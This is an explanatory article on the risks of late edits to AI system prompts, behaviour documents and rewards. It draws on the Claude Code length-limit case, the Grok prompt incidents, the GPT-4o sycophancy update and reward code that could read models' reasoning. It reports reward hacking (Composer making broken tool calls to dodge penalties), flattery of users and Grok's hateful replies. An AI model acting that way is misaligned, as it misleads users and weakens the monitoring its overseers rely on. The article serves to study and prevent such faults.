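# Last-minute changes to AI system prompts, specifications and rewards: error risk and safeguards

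## What counts as a late change to an AI specification

An AI specification is the material a developer uses to set how an AI system behaves. For a chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, it has three parts. The system prompt is the standing instructions the operator puts before every conversation. A written behaviour document describes how the model should act. The reward is a score used to adjust the model during training. Developers revise all three often, and some revisions come in the last days or hours before a release, when the launch date leaves little time for checking and the people making them may be short of sleep.

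No study has followed late changes to AI systems from the edit to the harm. The evidence consists of companies' own accounts of particular failures, and research on ordinary software, sleep and other industries. That research may not carry over to AI, partly because a prompt is written in plain English and no compiler will reject a badly judged sentence.

### Where each part sits between training and release

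The system prompt is closest to the user. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, Claude's web, desktop and mobile apps use one at the start of every conversation. It supplies current facts, for instance about the company's products, and encourages habits such as discussing topics objectively. Anthropic updates the prompt periodically, but the updates do not apply to the API, which other firms use to build Claude into their own software. An edit needs no retraining and takes effect once the servers send out the new text. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list a system prompt update on 22 January 2026 that gave GPT-5.2 Instant a more conversational default personality.

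Behaviour documents, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution, are longer than system prompts and act more slowly, because they shape the model through training. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, put Anthropic's document at over 35,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), more than ten times the length of the published system prompt for Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic uses its constitution at several stages of training. Claude generates training material from the text, including sample conversations, answers that fit the document and rankings of possible answers, and future models can train on this material.

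OpenAI explains in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that any employee may propose a change to the document, that a broad group from several departments approves the final text, and that the writers usually aim to describe behaviour up to three months ahead. Training may lag behind the text. A sentence added just before a launch therefore does little to change the model being released, unless it also goes into the prompt. It is more likely to create a gap between the behaviour the company has announced and the behaviour users see.

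The reward takes effect earliest, during training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how engineers take a base model, fine-tune it on examples of good answers and then begin reinforcement learning. In that stage, the model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Several signals operate at once, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and their relative weights shape the resulting model. The finished candidate then goes through automated evaluations, hands-on trials by expert staff, safety tests and an A/B test, in which a small number of users try the new version and the company studies their reactions. A team that changes the reward in the final week has to repeat some of the training, and then either repeat the checks or skip them.

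At OpenAI this cycle produced five major updates to GPT-4o in roughly a year. The cycle can run much faster. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor retrains its coding model, Composer, on live users' reactions and ships a new version as often as every five hours. Each cycle collects billions of tokens of user interaction, turns them into reward signals, adjusts the model and runs evaluations before release. Reward faults still got through. Cursor at first discarded examples in which the model had called a software tool incorrectly, and Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because discarded attempts carried no penalty. The team then changed the reward to penalise broken calls.

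### Late in the cycle, late at night

A change is late when it comes so close to release that it gets less review, testing or trial use than an ordinary change. The time left before release matters only because it limits this checking. Three days may be enough for a one-line prompt edit with good tests, while a new reward signal may need more than three weeks.

An edit to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, is a borderline case. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company began tuning the tool a few weeks before it released Claude Opus 4.7. It added a prompt instruction that capped the length of the model's answers, tested the instruction internally for several weeks, saw no regressions and shipped it with the model on 16 April 2026. It removed the instruction four days later, after one evaluation in a broader set showed a 3% drop. The edit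 was faulty and came near a release, but because it was tested for several weeks, it is doubtful whether it counts as a late change under the definition above.

A late-night change is one that somebody makes at night, whatever the release date. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) includes a statement about one such change from the team behind Grok, the chatbot on the social network X. At about 11 PM Pacific time on 7 July 2025, an update to the surrounding code reactivated a set of obsolete instructions, and the chatbot used them for 16 hours before the team disabled it. We can't tell from the hour alone whether the change had skipped any checks or whether its author was tired, since some people start work in the afternoon.

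Night-time edits can also be repairs. When OpenAI concluded on a Sunday that its April 2025 update to GPT-4o had gone wrong, staff changed the system prompt late that night to limit the damage. A complete ban on night-time edits would have left users with the fault for longer. New versions of Composer can go out several times a day with no single launch date to meet, so none of them needs to be late in the sense used here.

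### Four reasons a late change might be riskier

If late changes do contain more faults, or do more damage, than early ones, there could be several reasons. The author may have been tired or hurried. These are separate causes, since a well-rested engineer with twenty minutes left may not reread the edit, while an exhausted one with a free week can leave it until morning. A deadline can also shorten testing, which makes the same mistake more likely to reach users.

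The remaining possibility is that the problem was harder to begin with. Teams tend to settle easy questions early, and those still open in the last week are often there because earlier attempts failed. The Claude Code instruction fits this description. Opus 4.7 was wordy, which Anthropic says made it better at hard problems but also used more tokens. Any instruction to be brief risked some loss of ability, even if a well-rested author wrote it long before launch.

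These explanations call for different remedies. Shorter working hours do not relieve deadline pressure, and a later deadline does not make a hard trade-off easy. The explanations also make fault statistics harder to interpret. If late changes are more often emergency repairs to stubborn problems, they will have a higher fault rate even where lateness itself causes none of the faults. This is a form of selection bias, and simply counting faults by date cannot remove it.

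### Expected harm

The risk of a change is the product of three quantities:

expected harm = q × m × L

Here q is the chance that the change contains a fault, m is the chance that the checks miss such a fault, and L is the harm the fault does before somebody reverses the change. Fatigue, hurry and a hard problem raise q. Thinner checking and tired reviewers raise m. The checks include all testing before the change reaches its first outside user, so a fault that staff catch in internal trials counts as caught, while one that surfaces among the first thousand customers counts as missed and has already done some of the harm in L.

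In an invented example, an ordinary change has q = 0.05 and m = 0.2, and a fault that escapes causes L = 1,000 user-hours of bad behaviour, so the expected harm is 10 user-hours. If the change is late, and q doubles to 0.1 and m triples to 0.6, the expected harm rises to 60. Giving the author sleep and enough time restores q and brings the harm down to 30. Restoring the full set of checks instead brings it down to 20. Releasing the late change to 5% of users first, and stopping there if the fault appears, cuts L to 50 and the expected harm to 3, less than for the ordinary change. That last figure depends on the fault being visible in a small sample, which is a large assumption for something as diffuse as a model's tone.

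Other fields multiply the same kinds of quantity. In the Institute for Healthcare Improvement's *Failure Modes and Effects Analysis (FMEA)* (2017), a hospital team goes through a process step by step and scores each possible failure from 1 to 10 on how likely it is to occur, to escape detection and to cause severe harm. The team then multiplies the three scores, which gives a number from 1 to 1,000. In the worked example, the risk that patients receive drugs their doctors have discontinued gets 10 × 5 × 5 = 250. The scores are judgements on a scale (a 10 need not be twice as likely as a 5), so the product is used to rank problems. In q × m × L, the first two terms are actual probabilities, so the product is in units of harm, provided that somebody can estimate those probabilities.

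L can be broken down further. In *Know thy enemy*, Matt Brown describes a method that a Google reliability team uses with customers. The team adds the average time to detect a failure to the average time to repair it, then multiplies the sum by the number of failures a year and the share of users affected. For changes to a specification, the number of failures a year is the number of changes times q times m. The other terms in Brown's formula make up most of L, but they leave out severity. Brown was counting minutes of poor service, which are roughly alike, whereas an hour of excessive flattery and an hour of dangerous medical advice differ in severity. Brown also warns against treating the results as precise and recommends aiming for estimates within a factor of ten of the truth. Even that would be hard for AI specifications, since nobody has published values of q or m.

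Each safeguard works on one factor or another:

- Rest and realistic deadlines lower q. A change freeze, a period in which only approved exceptions may go in, works at the same point by reducing the number of changes that could be faulty.
- Review by a second person and testing lower m. So does ablation, which means removing one element, such as a line of a prompt, to measure what it does.
- Staged rollout, which starts with a small share of users known as the canary, lowers L by limiting how many people a fault reaches. Monitoring shortens the time to detect it, and rollback, the return to the previous version, shortens the time to repair.
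- A soak period, a minimum time in limited use before a change goes further, lowers m if the limited use is internal and L if it involves customers.

In *Are your SLOs realistic?*, a guide for Google's cloud customers, Sachto (2022) advises that rolling back a release or diverting traffic usually helps users much faster than building a corrected version, even though the cause remains.

The formula's factors are not quite independent, and the changes it treats as separate can interact. A fault that gets through because nobody thought to test for it may go unnoticed after release for the same reason, so m and L rise together and multiplying their averages gives too low a figure. For example, a bug that Anthropic shipped in Claude Code on 26 March 2026 and fixed on 10 April had passed several human and automated reviews as well as the tests, and engineers then needed more than a week to find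 and confirm its cause. The length limit caused harm by interacting with other prompt edits, so a team that estimates q line by line will miss some of the combined risk.

### From a prompt edit to published weights

How large L can grow depends on how easily the developer can reverse the change. A prompt is the easiest to reverse because the old text still exists. A model version on the developer's own servers is the next easiest, as long as the company has kept the previous version. Faults that a model has learned from its reward are harder to remove. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins to a reward for a playful, "nerdy" style. OpenAI removed that reward, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it had the habit too. The company resorted to an instruction in its coding tool's prompt.

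| What changed | What taking it back involves | Recorded case |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Restoring the old text | Claude Code length limit, in use for 4 days (Anthropic) |
| A setting outside the model | Restoring the old value | GPT-5.2's "Extended" thinking time, which OpenAI lowered by mistake, wrong for 25 days (OpenAI) |
| Model version on the developer's servers | Switching back to the stored version | An o4-mini version, withdrawn in under a week (OpenAI); GPT-4o, where the switch took about 24 hours (OpenAI) |
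| Reward or behaviour document that has already shaped a model | Correcting the source and training again, with a prompt as a stopgap | Goblin habit, which carried over into GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) |
| Published model weights | Nothing recalls the copies | The gpt-oss models of August 2025, for use on customers' own machines (OpenAI) |

A change that is easy to reverse is not always reversed quickly. Restoring a thinking-time setting is a small job, yet the mistake lasted 25 days, longer than either of the faulty model versions in the table. In such cases, most of L is the time before somebody notices the fault and decides to act. Late changes also tend to be easy to reverse, because in the last days before a launch the prompt is usually the only part of the specification that a team can still change without retraining. Teams therefore make last-minute fixes in the prompt, even for faults that began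 in the reward.

The weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, are the extreme case. Once a developer publishes them, anyone with a copy can keep running the faulty version, and the developer cannot roll those copies back.

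## How an edited system prompt goes wrong

A small edit to a system prompt can change a model's behaviour on subjects unrelated to the edit, partly because the prompt is included in every conversation. A programmer can put a rule inside a function that runs only in certain cases. A prompt writer can add a condition, such as "when the user asks about politics", but the model may not follow it.

A language model also writes its answer one token at a time, and each token depends on all the text before it, so an added sentence that changes an early word can change everything that follows. Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026) observed this in *Dating the Model* when they changed only the date in a system prompt. The questions had nothing to do with the date, but the model began its reasoning with slightly different words, and the differences grew until some final answers changed.

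*The Regression Tax* (Tank and Nama, 2026) measured side effects of this kind in AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. Tank and Nama compared agents given "skills", packages of written instructions for office work, with the same agents without them. Over 18 comparisons, the skills fixed 553 task runs and broke 324 that had succeeded without them. In 14 of the 81 broken runs that Tank and Nama examined closely, the agent had never opened a skill, and the short descriptions in its system prompt seem to have been enough to change what it did. Each condition ran only once, so chance accounts for some of the changes in both directions.

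Instructions can also conflict with each other, and the model still produces an answer, with no error message to alert the author. Mason (2026), in *Arbiter*, analysed the 1,490-line system prompt of Claude Code and found 21 places where instructions interfered. Four were direct contradictions: the general rules required the model always to use a to-do list tool, while the rules for saving code changes forbade it. In 13 others, the same rule appeared in two or three places in slightly different words. Those copies still agreed, but an editor who changes one and misses the rest creates a new conflict. Mason estimates that a mechanical check could have caught 20 of the 21, but worked from the text and did not measure how often the conflicts changed the model's behaviour.

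Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis (2026), in *Configuration, Not Conscience*, searched 407 system prompts from 62 vendors and found that 286 contained wording that favours both brevity and thoroughness. Most of the prompts are leaks that nobody can verify, and the two demands need not conflict, since a prompt may sensibly ask for short chat replies and long reports. But an editor who adds another line about length to such a prompt cannot easily predict how the model will balance it against the existing ones.

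### The length limit in Claude Code

Anthropic added a line of this kind to Claude Code with the release of Opus 4.7. The instruction was to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words" and to limit final answers to 100 words unless the task required more detail. A tool call is a step in which the model opens a file or runs a command. The 25-word limit had no such exception, so it applied equally to a trivial edit and a long search for a bug.

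Anthropic does not explain how the instruction, which did not mention code quality, made the code worse. Wordiness helps Opus 4.7 with hard problems, so the limit may have cut text in which the model was working something out. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) quotes a user with a similar theory, that a model discouraged from explaining its thinking also skips the remarks that would have exposed a mistake.

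Anthropic's internal testing missed the fault. The company found it only because it was already investigating complaints that had begun in March over two other changes, a lower default for thinking effort and a caching bug. During that investigation, engineers ran more ablations on the prompt with a broader set of evaluations and found the 3% drop in both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Without the earlier complaints, the fault might have lasted longer than four days.

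Nobody rushed this edit, so it shows how hard prompt changes are under ordinary conditions. Running the same tests for more weeks would probably not have helped, because they did not include the evaluation that revealed the fault. A team with two days left faces the same difficulty and has less chance to broaden its tests.

The engineers also could not have relied on intuition about brevity, because an instruction to be brief can raise scores on one set of problems and lower them on another. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) reports that on problems where large models tend to do worse than small ones, the large models improved when they had to be brief. They scored 66.5% with short reasoning and 61.7% when they could give only the answer, which suggests that some reasoning helps but that the models normally write too much of it.

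Anthropic now promises to run a broad suite of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt. It also promises a soak period and a gradual rollout for any change that might make the model less capable.

### Three incidents with Grok

The faults in Grok's prompt were far more visible. The first came to light in February 2025, about a week after its developer, xAI, released Grok 3. Nolan (2025) reports in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* that the prompt included an instruction to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said that an employee had added it without asking anyone for confirmation, thinking it would help. Users could read Grok's system prompt, and some of them spotted the line. Babuschkin said that xAI then reverted the change immediately.

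Restoring the prompt may not have restored Grok's earlier behaviour. According to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025), Grok still gave softer answers to the same questions after the line was removed. In tests that April, Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as major sources of disinformation, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suspected that xAI was also using other controls, such as further training of the model.

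The second incident began at about 3:15 AM Pacific time on 14 May 2025, when somebody changed the prompt that Grok used for its replies on X. Grok began to write about "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to users who had asked about unrelated subjects, such as a picture of a dog or a baseball player's performance. In a statement that VentureBeat printed, xAI said that the change was unauthorised, had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and had bypassed the company's review process for prompts.

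The next day Grok also cast doubt on the figure of six million Jews killed in the Holocaust. The Decoder suggested this might be a side effect of the same edit, since Grok had reportedly received an instruction to be sceptical of mainstream narratives. The text of that instruction came from Grok itself, which is weak evidence, and xAI had not confirmed a link.

Here too, the time of the edit is not evidence that its author was tired. xAI did not name the person or say how long they had been working, and someone who wants to avoid review has a reason to act while the reviewers are asleep.

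xAI promised three remedies in May. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, where the public could comment on every change. It would add checks so that employees could not modify the prompt without review. And a monitoring team would work around the clock to catch bad answers that automated systems had missed.

In the third incident, less than two months later, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". In an account reproduced by Engadget, xAI blamed a 7 July update that brought a set of obsolete instructions back into use. The company removed instructions experimentally and traced the behaviour to three lines. One encouraged Grok to be blunt and not to fear offending "people who are politically correct". Another required it to reflect the tone, context and language of the post it was answering. The third began "Reply to the post just like a human,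 keep it engaging".

Grok was replying to posts on a social network, some of them hateful. According to xAI, the instruction on tone led Grok to follow earlier posts in a thread when it should have answered responsibly or refused, and the lines together led it to set aside its core values to make its replies engaging. Most of the lines could pass for ordinary style advice, and a reviewer who tested them only on friendly posts would have seen nothing wrong.

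A second possible cause is an edit xAI made to Grok's public instructions over the 4 July weekend, which PolitiFact reports, citing The Verge. The new text told Grok to assume that media viewpoints are biased and not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims. xAI blamed only the older lines, but the new ones closely resemble them, and outsiders cannot tell how much each contributed.

The remedies from May had not prevented this. In the *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), from Senator Hickenlooper's office, members of Congress asked which of the promised checks the company had put in place. xAI said a change to the surrounding code had introduced the obsolete lines. A rule that covered only edits to the prompt might therefore have missed them even if staff had followed it. The monitoring also seems to have been slow, since xAI noticed the bad replies only the morning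 after the update.

After the shutdown, xAI removed the old code, restructured the system and published the new prompt. Willison (2025) describes further prompt changes a week later, on 15 July. One required Grok's answers to come from its own analysis, not from the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI. Another addressed a problem in which the name Hitler came up as Grok's surname. Each of these fixes added to a system prompt and had the same potential for side effects.

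### How sensitive models are to wording

Some older studies found large changes in a model's accuracy when only the wording or format of its input changed. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a gap of up to 76 percentage points between formats with the same meaning. In *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025), changing the character that separates the examples in a prompt shifted accuracy by 30 points.

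Part of this sensitivity comes from the scoring. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models with 12 wordings of each task. When software scored the answers by the probability the model gave to each option, Gemma-2's accuracy on a set of science questions ranged from 25% to 90% across the wordings. When another model judged whether the answers were right in substance, the standard deviation fell from 28 points to half a point. Many of the answers first marked wrong were correct but in an unexpected form.

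Individual answers varied more than the averages. Hua and colleagues had people grade a sample of answers, and for 73% of the questions the graders reached the same verdict under all 12 wordings. For the other 27%, some wordings produced a right answer and others a wrong one. An edit can therefore leave the overall score almost unchanged while some users get worse answers and others get better ones.

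Recent commercial models are still sensitive to changes in a question that don't alter its meaning. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested such changes on six multiple-choice tests. The table gives the average drop in accuracy, in percentage points, from the original questions to the worst variant for each kind of change.

| Model | Typos and spacing | Extra characters at start or end | Added context | Paraphrase |
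|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.49 | 1.87 | 1.56 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5, minimal thinking | 9.32 | 0.77 | 4.75 | 5.66 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.42 | 21.61 | 14.78 | 0.00 |

Paraphrasing hardly affected Claude Opus 4.5, but GPT-5 lost more than five points, so a team cannot assume that a rewording that is safe for one model is safe for another. The tests changed the question, not the system prompt, and ran each variant only once, so some of the variation is random.

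Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' work on dates is closer to the case of an edited system prompt. They ran nine open models with each date in 2024. Accuracy on the best and worst dates differed by an average of 2.5 points in multiple-choice tests, 7.8 in mathematics and 4.8 in programming. The most affected model in mathematics had a gap of 14 points. These gaps are between the extremes of 366 dates, and the typical variation was much smaller. For one model on one test, the standard deviation was 0.78% of the average score, and six different wordings of the system prompt produced the same figure.

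A 3% drop on a single evaluation, such as the one that led Anthropic to withdraw its length limit, is no larger than some shifts that meaningless edits have caused in other models. Anthropic saw the drop in two models, which makes an accident less likely, because in the date experiments a given date moved two models' scores in the same direction only 51% of the time, about what chance would produce.

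The length limit and the three Grok lines were new instructions about style or manner, and there is some evidence that such instructions can make a model's results worse. *Cross-Lingual Prompt Steerability* (2025) found that system prompt components setting a role, a style or a way of behaving were associated with lower accuracy and consistency, and that models sometimes put style ahead of the task. This is a correlation, but a small experiment in *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents* (2026) points the same way. The researchers added a worked example and an instruction about plain punctuation to a prompt, and results on two polynomial tasks got worse. When they tested each addition alone, both did some harm, the punctuation instruction apparently more. They went back to the original prompt.

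Prompts that perform well may also be less sensitive to rewording. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2026) covers 12,000 instructions, each written in 11 styles, and performance varied less across styles for the instructions with higher average performance.

### How developers edit, document and test prompts

Open-source projects record their changes publicly, so they are the best place to see how people edit prompts in practice. In *Prompting in the Wild*, Tafreshipour, Almeida and colleagues (2024) traced 1,262 prompt changes in 243 such projects. Additions made up 30.1% of the changes and removals 8.8%. Developers mentioned the prompt in only 21.9% of the commit messages for these changes, and most of those mentions were as vague as "Update prompts". Such messages would have given little help to anyone deciding later whether a line could be removed.

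The researchers also looked for contradictions that the edits had introduced, and confirmed 15 in 1,262 changes, or about 1.2%. One prompt included a request for chapters that were "not short", followed by "Keep it short!". In another, a developer had cut the size of each block of code from 400 lines to 150 but left a request for the next 400 lines at the end. The 1.2% figure is a minimum for one kind of fault. It is not an estimate of q, the chance that a change contains any fault, because an edit can do harm without contradicting anything. For example, none of the three lines that xAI blamed in July contradicted the others.

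There is little evidence on whether the edits worked. Of 101 projects with documented prompt changes, only seven had test cases or example inputs that Tafreshipour and colleagues could run. The output changed as the developer had intended in four, did not change in two, and changed in an unintended way in one. Seven cases are too few to establish a failure rate. The lack of usable tests in the other 94 is better evidence of how developers work, although these were open-source projects, and large AI companies test more.

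Prompts also accumulate old instructions. In *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?*, Chakrabarti (2026) followed the instruction files that programmers write for coding agents in 1,867 repositories. The number of instructions in a file more than tripled over its life, and the median file ended with 39. The older a line was, the less likely anyone was to delete it. Chakrabarti argues that adding a line is easy, while deleting one safely requires knowing why it is there, and only 0.9% of the instructions recorded a reason. Removing a line to see what happens doesn't fully replace knowing its purpose. If two lines do the same job, removing either one changes nothing, but removing both causes a failure. A full check would therefore have to cover every combination of lines, or about 550 billion combinations for 39 instructions.

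Chakrabarti ran an experiment in which AI models maintained prompts, and let some of the models attach a comment to each line explaining why it was there. Those models' prompts ended up 1.4% larger than a reference version, while prompts without comments ended up 211% larger, and both met the same share of requirements. No one has tested whether human teams would gain as much, but a recorded reason would also help a tired or hurried editor who did not write the original line.

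Commercial prompts change a lot between releases. Patsakis and colleagues counted an average of 1,319 words added or removed per release in Anthropic's published prompts for its Sonnet models. Testing has difficulty keeping up. *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (2025) points out that a developer can revise a prompt in seconds, but writing test cases for the many unusual situations it will meet is slow.

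Even with good test cases, a team has to decide what counts as failure. *From Prompting to Engineering* (2026) lists as an open question in the field how much run-to-run variation in a model's output is acceptable and how much is a regression. If a score falls by 2% on the evening before a launch, the team may have no agreed way to tell whether the new line in the prompt caused the drop.

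## How a changed reward goes wrong

A reward affects the finished model only through the habits that high scores reinforced. It leaves no text in the model to check for mistakes, whereas anyone with access to a system prompt can read it and look for the bad line.

When developers use several reward signals, the training code has to merge their scores into a total. The simplest way is a weighted sum:

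R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + w₃r₃

Each r is the score from one signal, and each w is the weight the developers give that signal. OpenAI has not published its weights or formula.

A signal's influence also depends on how widely its scores vary. If correctness scores all fall between 0.7 and 0.8 while approval scores run from 0 to 1, approval will determine most comparisons even if its weight is lower. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI rescaled their reward to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 to keep its scale consistent. Without such rescaling, a new version of one grader can shift the balance between signals even if the weights stay the same.

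### Two small changes that reverse a ranking

In an invented example, a user asks a chatbot to judge a plan for a business that would run out of cash in its third month. A frank answer points this out, while a flattering one praises the plan and mentions cash only in passing. The main signal, which scores accuracy and usefulness, gives the frank answer 0.8 and the flattering one 0.6. Users would give the frank answer 0.5 and the flattering one 0.9.

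The team is considering two new signals, one from thumbs-up clicks and one from how often users come back. For simplicity, suppose both give the users' scores of 0.5 and 0.9, and each would take a weight of 0.2 from the main signal.

| Reward | Frank answer | Flattering answer | Flattering share after light training (β = 0.1) | Flattering share after heavy training (β = 0.02) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
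| Main signal only | 0.80 | 0.60 | 12% | under 0.01% |
| One approval signal added | 0.74 | 0.66 | 31% | 2% |
| Both approval signals added | 0.68 | 0.72 | 60% | 88% |

If only one of the new signals is added, the frank answer still scores higher than the flattering one. If both are added, approval makes up 40% of the weight and the flattering answer scores higher. The ranking flips once approval exceeds a third of the total weight.

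The last two columns show how often the trained model would give the flattering answer if it had started out giving each answer half the time. Each round of training starts from the model the previous round produced, so a preference too small to notice in one round accumulates over later rounds. Ziegler and colleagues used two million scored answers in each run.

Without a limit, this process can end in incoherent text that happens to score well. Ziegler and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty for moving away from the original model:

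R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)]

Here r is the score for answer y to prompt x, π is the probability that the model in training gives that answer, and ρ is the probability that the original model would have given it. A large β keeps the model close to its starting point, and a small one lets it pursue the score further. If training reaches the best possible result under this formula, the odds of the flattering answer over the frank one are the starting odds multiplied by

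e^((r_flattering − r_frank) / β)

Small changes in the weights can have large effects because the gap in scores is divided by β and then used as an exponent. In the table's last column, adding the second approval signal moves the gap by only 0.12 but multiplies the odds of flattery by about 400. A team that trained a separate model to test each signal would find flattery in 2% of each model's answers and could reasonably approve both signals.

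### What approval measures

Rewarding a model for human approval can go wrong because people often judge by whatever is quickest to check. Ziegler and colleagues used 60,000 human comparisons to train a model to summarise texts. Raters preferred its summaries to those written by people 96% of the time on one collection of texts and 84% on another, but the model had mostly learned to copy whole sentences. The researchers told raters to mark down inaccuracy but did not mention copying, and a copied sentence is usually true and easy to verify. They concluded that the raters had judged something other than the intended quality.

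Developers often train a second model to predict human preferences and use its predictions as the reward, which can further distort the reward. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared such models with human judges on pairs of answers that isolated surface features such as wordiness. On average, the features had a correlation of +0.36 with the models' preferences and −0.12 with people's, so the models were rewarding features that people, if anything, slightly disliked. Further training on specially built pairs reduced the average mismatch by only 6.9%.

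### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o resembles the invented example. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company wanted to make the model's default personality more intuitive. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. This worried OpenAI because many of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users had begun to ask it for deeply personal advice.

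The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, the model's memory of past conversations and fresher data. OpenAI normally tested such changes separately, merged them into one model and then evaluated the result. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift because it sometimes favours agreeable answers. It called this an early assessment and did not publish an experiment that removed the changes one at a time. Memory made the flattery worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect.

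The merged model then went through the usual checks. Automated evaluations, including those of behaviour, generally looked good, but none of the evaluations used to approve releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mainly with direct harm by malicious users.

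In the A/B test, the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. OpenAI judges such tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data it had just added to the reward. If training had taught the model to win approval at the expense of frankness, that fault would have counted as a success in this test. Ziegler and colleagues had warned of a similar problem in 2019. When the same raters both train and evaluate a model, a good result shows that the model has learned to please them, but not whether they were judging the right thing.

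The expert testers came closest to finding the problem. Some said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had to weigh these impressions against good results from its automated evaluations and A/B tests. It launched the update, and later called this "the wrong call". Willison thought the company's biggest mistake was trusting those results over the testers.

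The release and its reversal took less than a week:

- **Thursday 24 April:** OpenAI began sending the update to users, and finished on Friday.
- **Sunday 27 April:** After two days of watching early use, the company concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, to reduce much of the harm quickly.
- **Monday 28 April:** It began to restore the previous version. This took about 24 hours, because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid new faults.

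OpenAI blamed neither fatigue nor a deadline in its two statements. It also didn't say when it added the thumbs-up signal to the reward, so outsiders cannot tell whether this was a late change. In the formula for expected harm, the incident mainly concerns m, the chance that the checks miss a fault. As with the length limit in Claude Code, more time for the same tests would probably have changed nothing, but spending longer with the testers to find out what felt off might have helped.

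OpenAI responded by changing how it approves a release. It promised to treat problems of behaviour, including personality, deception and unreliability, as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the only evidence is indirect or a matter of judgement and the A/B test looks good. It also promised to:

- add tests for sycophancy to the release process, and measure more broadly whether models follow the Model Spec;
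- give more weight to hands-on trials in the final decision;
- offer some versions to volunteers before the general release;
- announce even subtle updates, with their known limitations.

The company had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle. It said it would revise how it collects and uses feedback to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction, and would use both training and system prompts to steer the model away from sycophancy.

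OpenAI's new ground for blocking a launch addresses the decision that failed in April. But it relies on managers to stop a release when the measurements are favourable and a few colleagues are uneasy, which is harder close to a launch date. OpenAI has not published figures on how often it has blocked a launch on this ground.

### A reversed sign in 2019

An older and much cruder fault occurred at OpenAI while Ziegler and colleagues were training a version of GPT-2, a small language model by today's standards, to continue text in a positive tone. Somebody reorganised the code and introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward, so training favoured the continuations that people rated lowest.

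A reversed reward would usually have produced gibberish, which is easy to recognise as a fault, but this bug also reversed the sign of the penalty for moving away from the original model. The two reversals presumably cancelled out for the penalty, because the model kept writing natural language. Raters had instructions to give very low scores to sexually explicit text, so with the reward reversed, the model soon wrote nothing else, however innocent the opening.

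The researchers were asleep during the run, so the fault continued until training had finished. They do not say when anyone edited the code or whether that person was tired, so the incident does not show that fatigue caused the bug. They suggested that any rater should have been able to halt the training, just as any worker in a Toyota factory can pull a cord to stop the line. A simpler check, scoring one plainly good and one plainly bad text before starting, would probably have exposed the reversal within minutes.

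The reversal happened in a research model and wasted a training run. The same error would matter far more in a system that nobody could later correct.

### Reasoning text that reached the reward

Reward code still contains serious errors, and the best-documented recent ones are Anthropic's. They concern the reasoning a model writes before its answer, which developers and automated monitors read for signs that the model is planning something it should not. If the reward depends on this reasoning, training can teach the model to write reasoning that looks good to the grader, making it less useful as evidence. Anthropic therefore tries to prevent the reasoning from affecting the reward.

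Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) disclosed that a technical error had let the model's reasoning factor into its reward in fewer than 0.01% of training episodes, each of which is one attempt at a task. The affected episodes occurred mostly late in training, and all involved a simulated user who asked for long reports on topics related to misuse.

Two months later, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) described a much larger error in the training of Claude Mythos Preview. The reward code had access to the model's reasoning in about 8% of episodes, all of which involved operating a computer through its screen, office work, or a small set of science and engineering tasks. The same error also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

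Anthropic revised the figures again in its August 2026 risk report, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes at length in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). The table shows the estimated share of training episodes in which the reward code had access to reasoning.

| Model | Earlier estimate | August 2026 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | under 0.01% (first error only) | 0.2% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | about 8% | 5.1% |
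| Claude Opus 4.7 | none given | 1.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | none given | 0.27% |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | none given | 2.7% |

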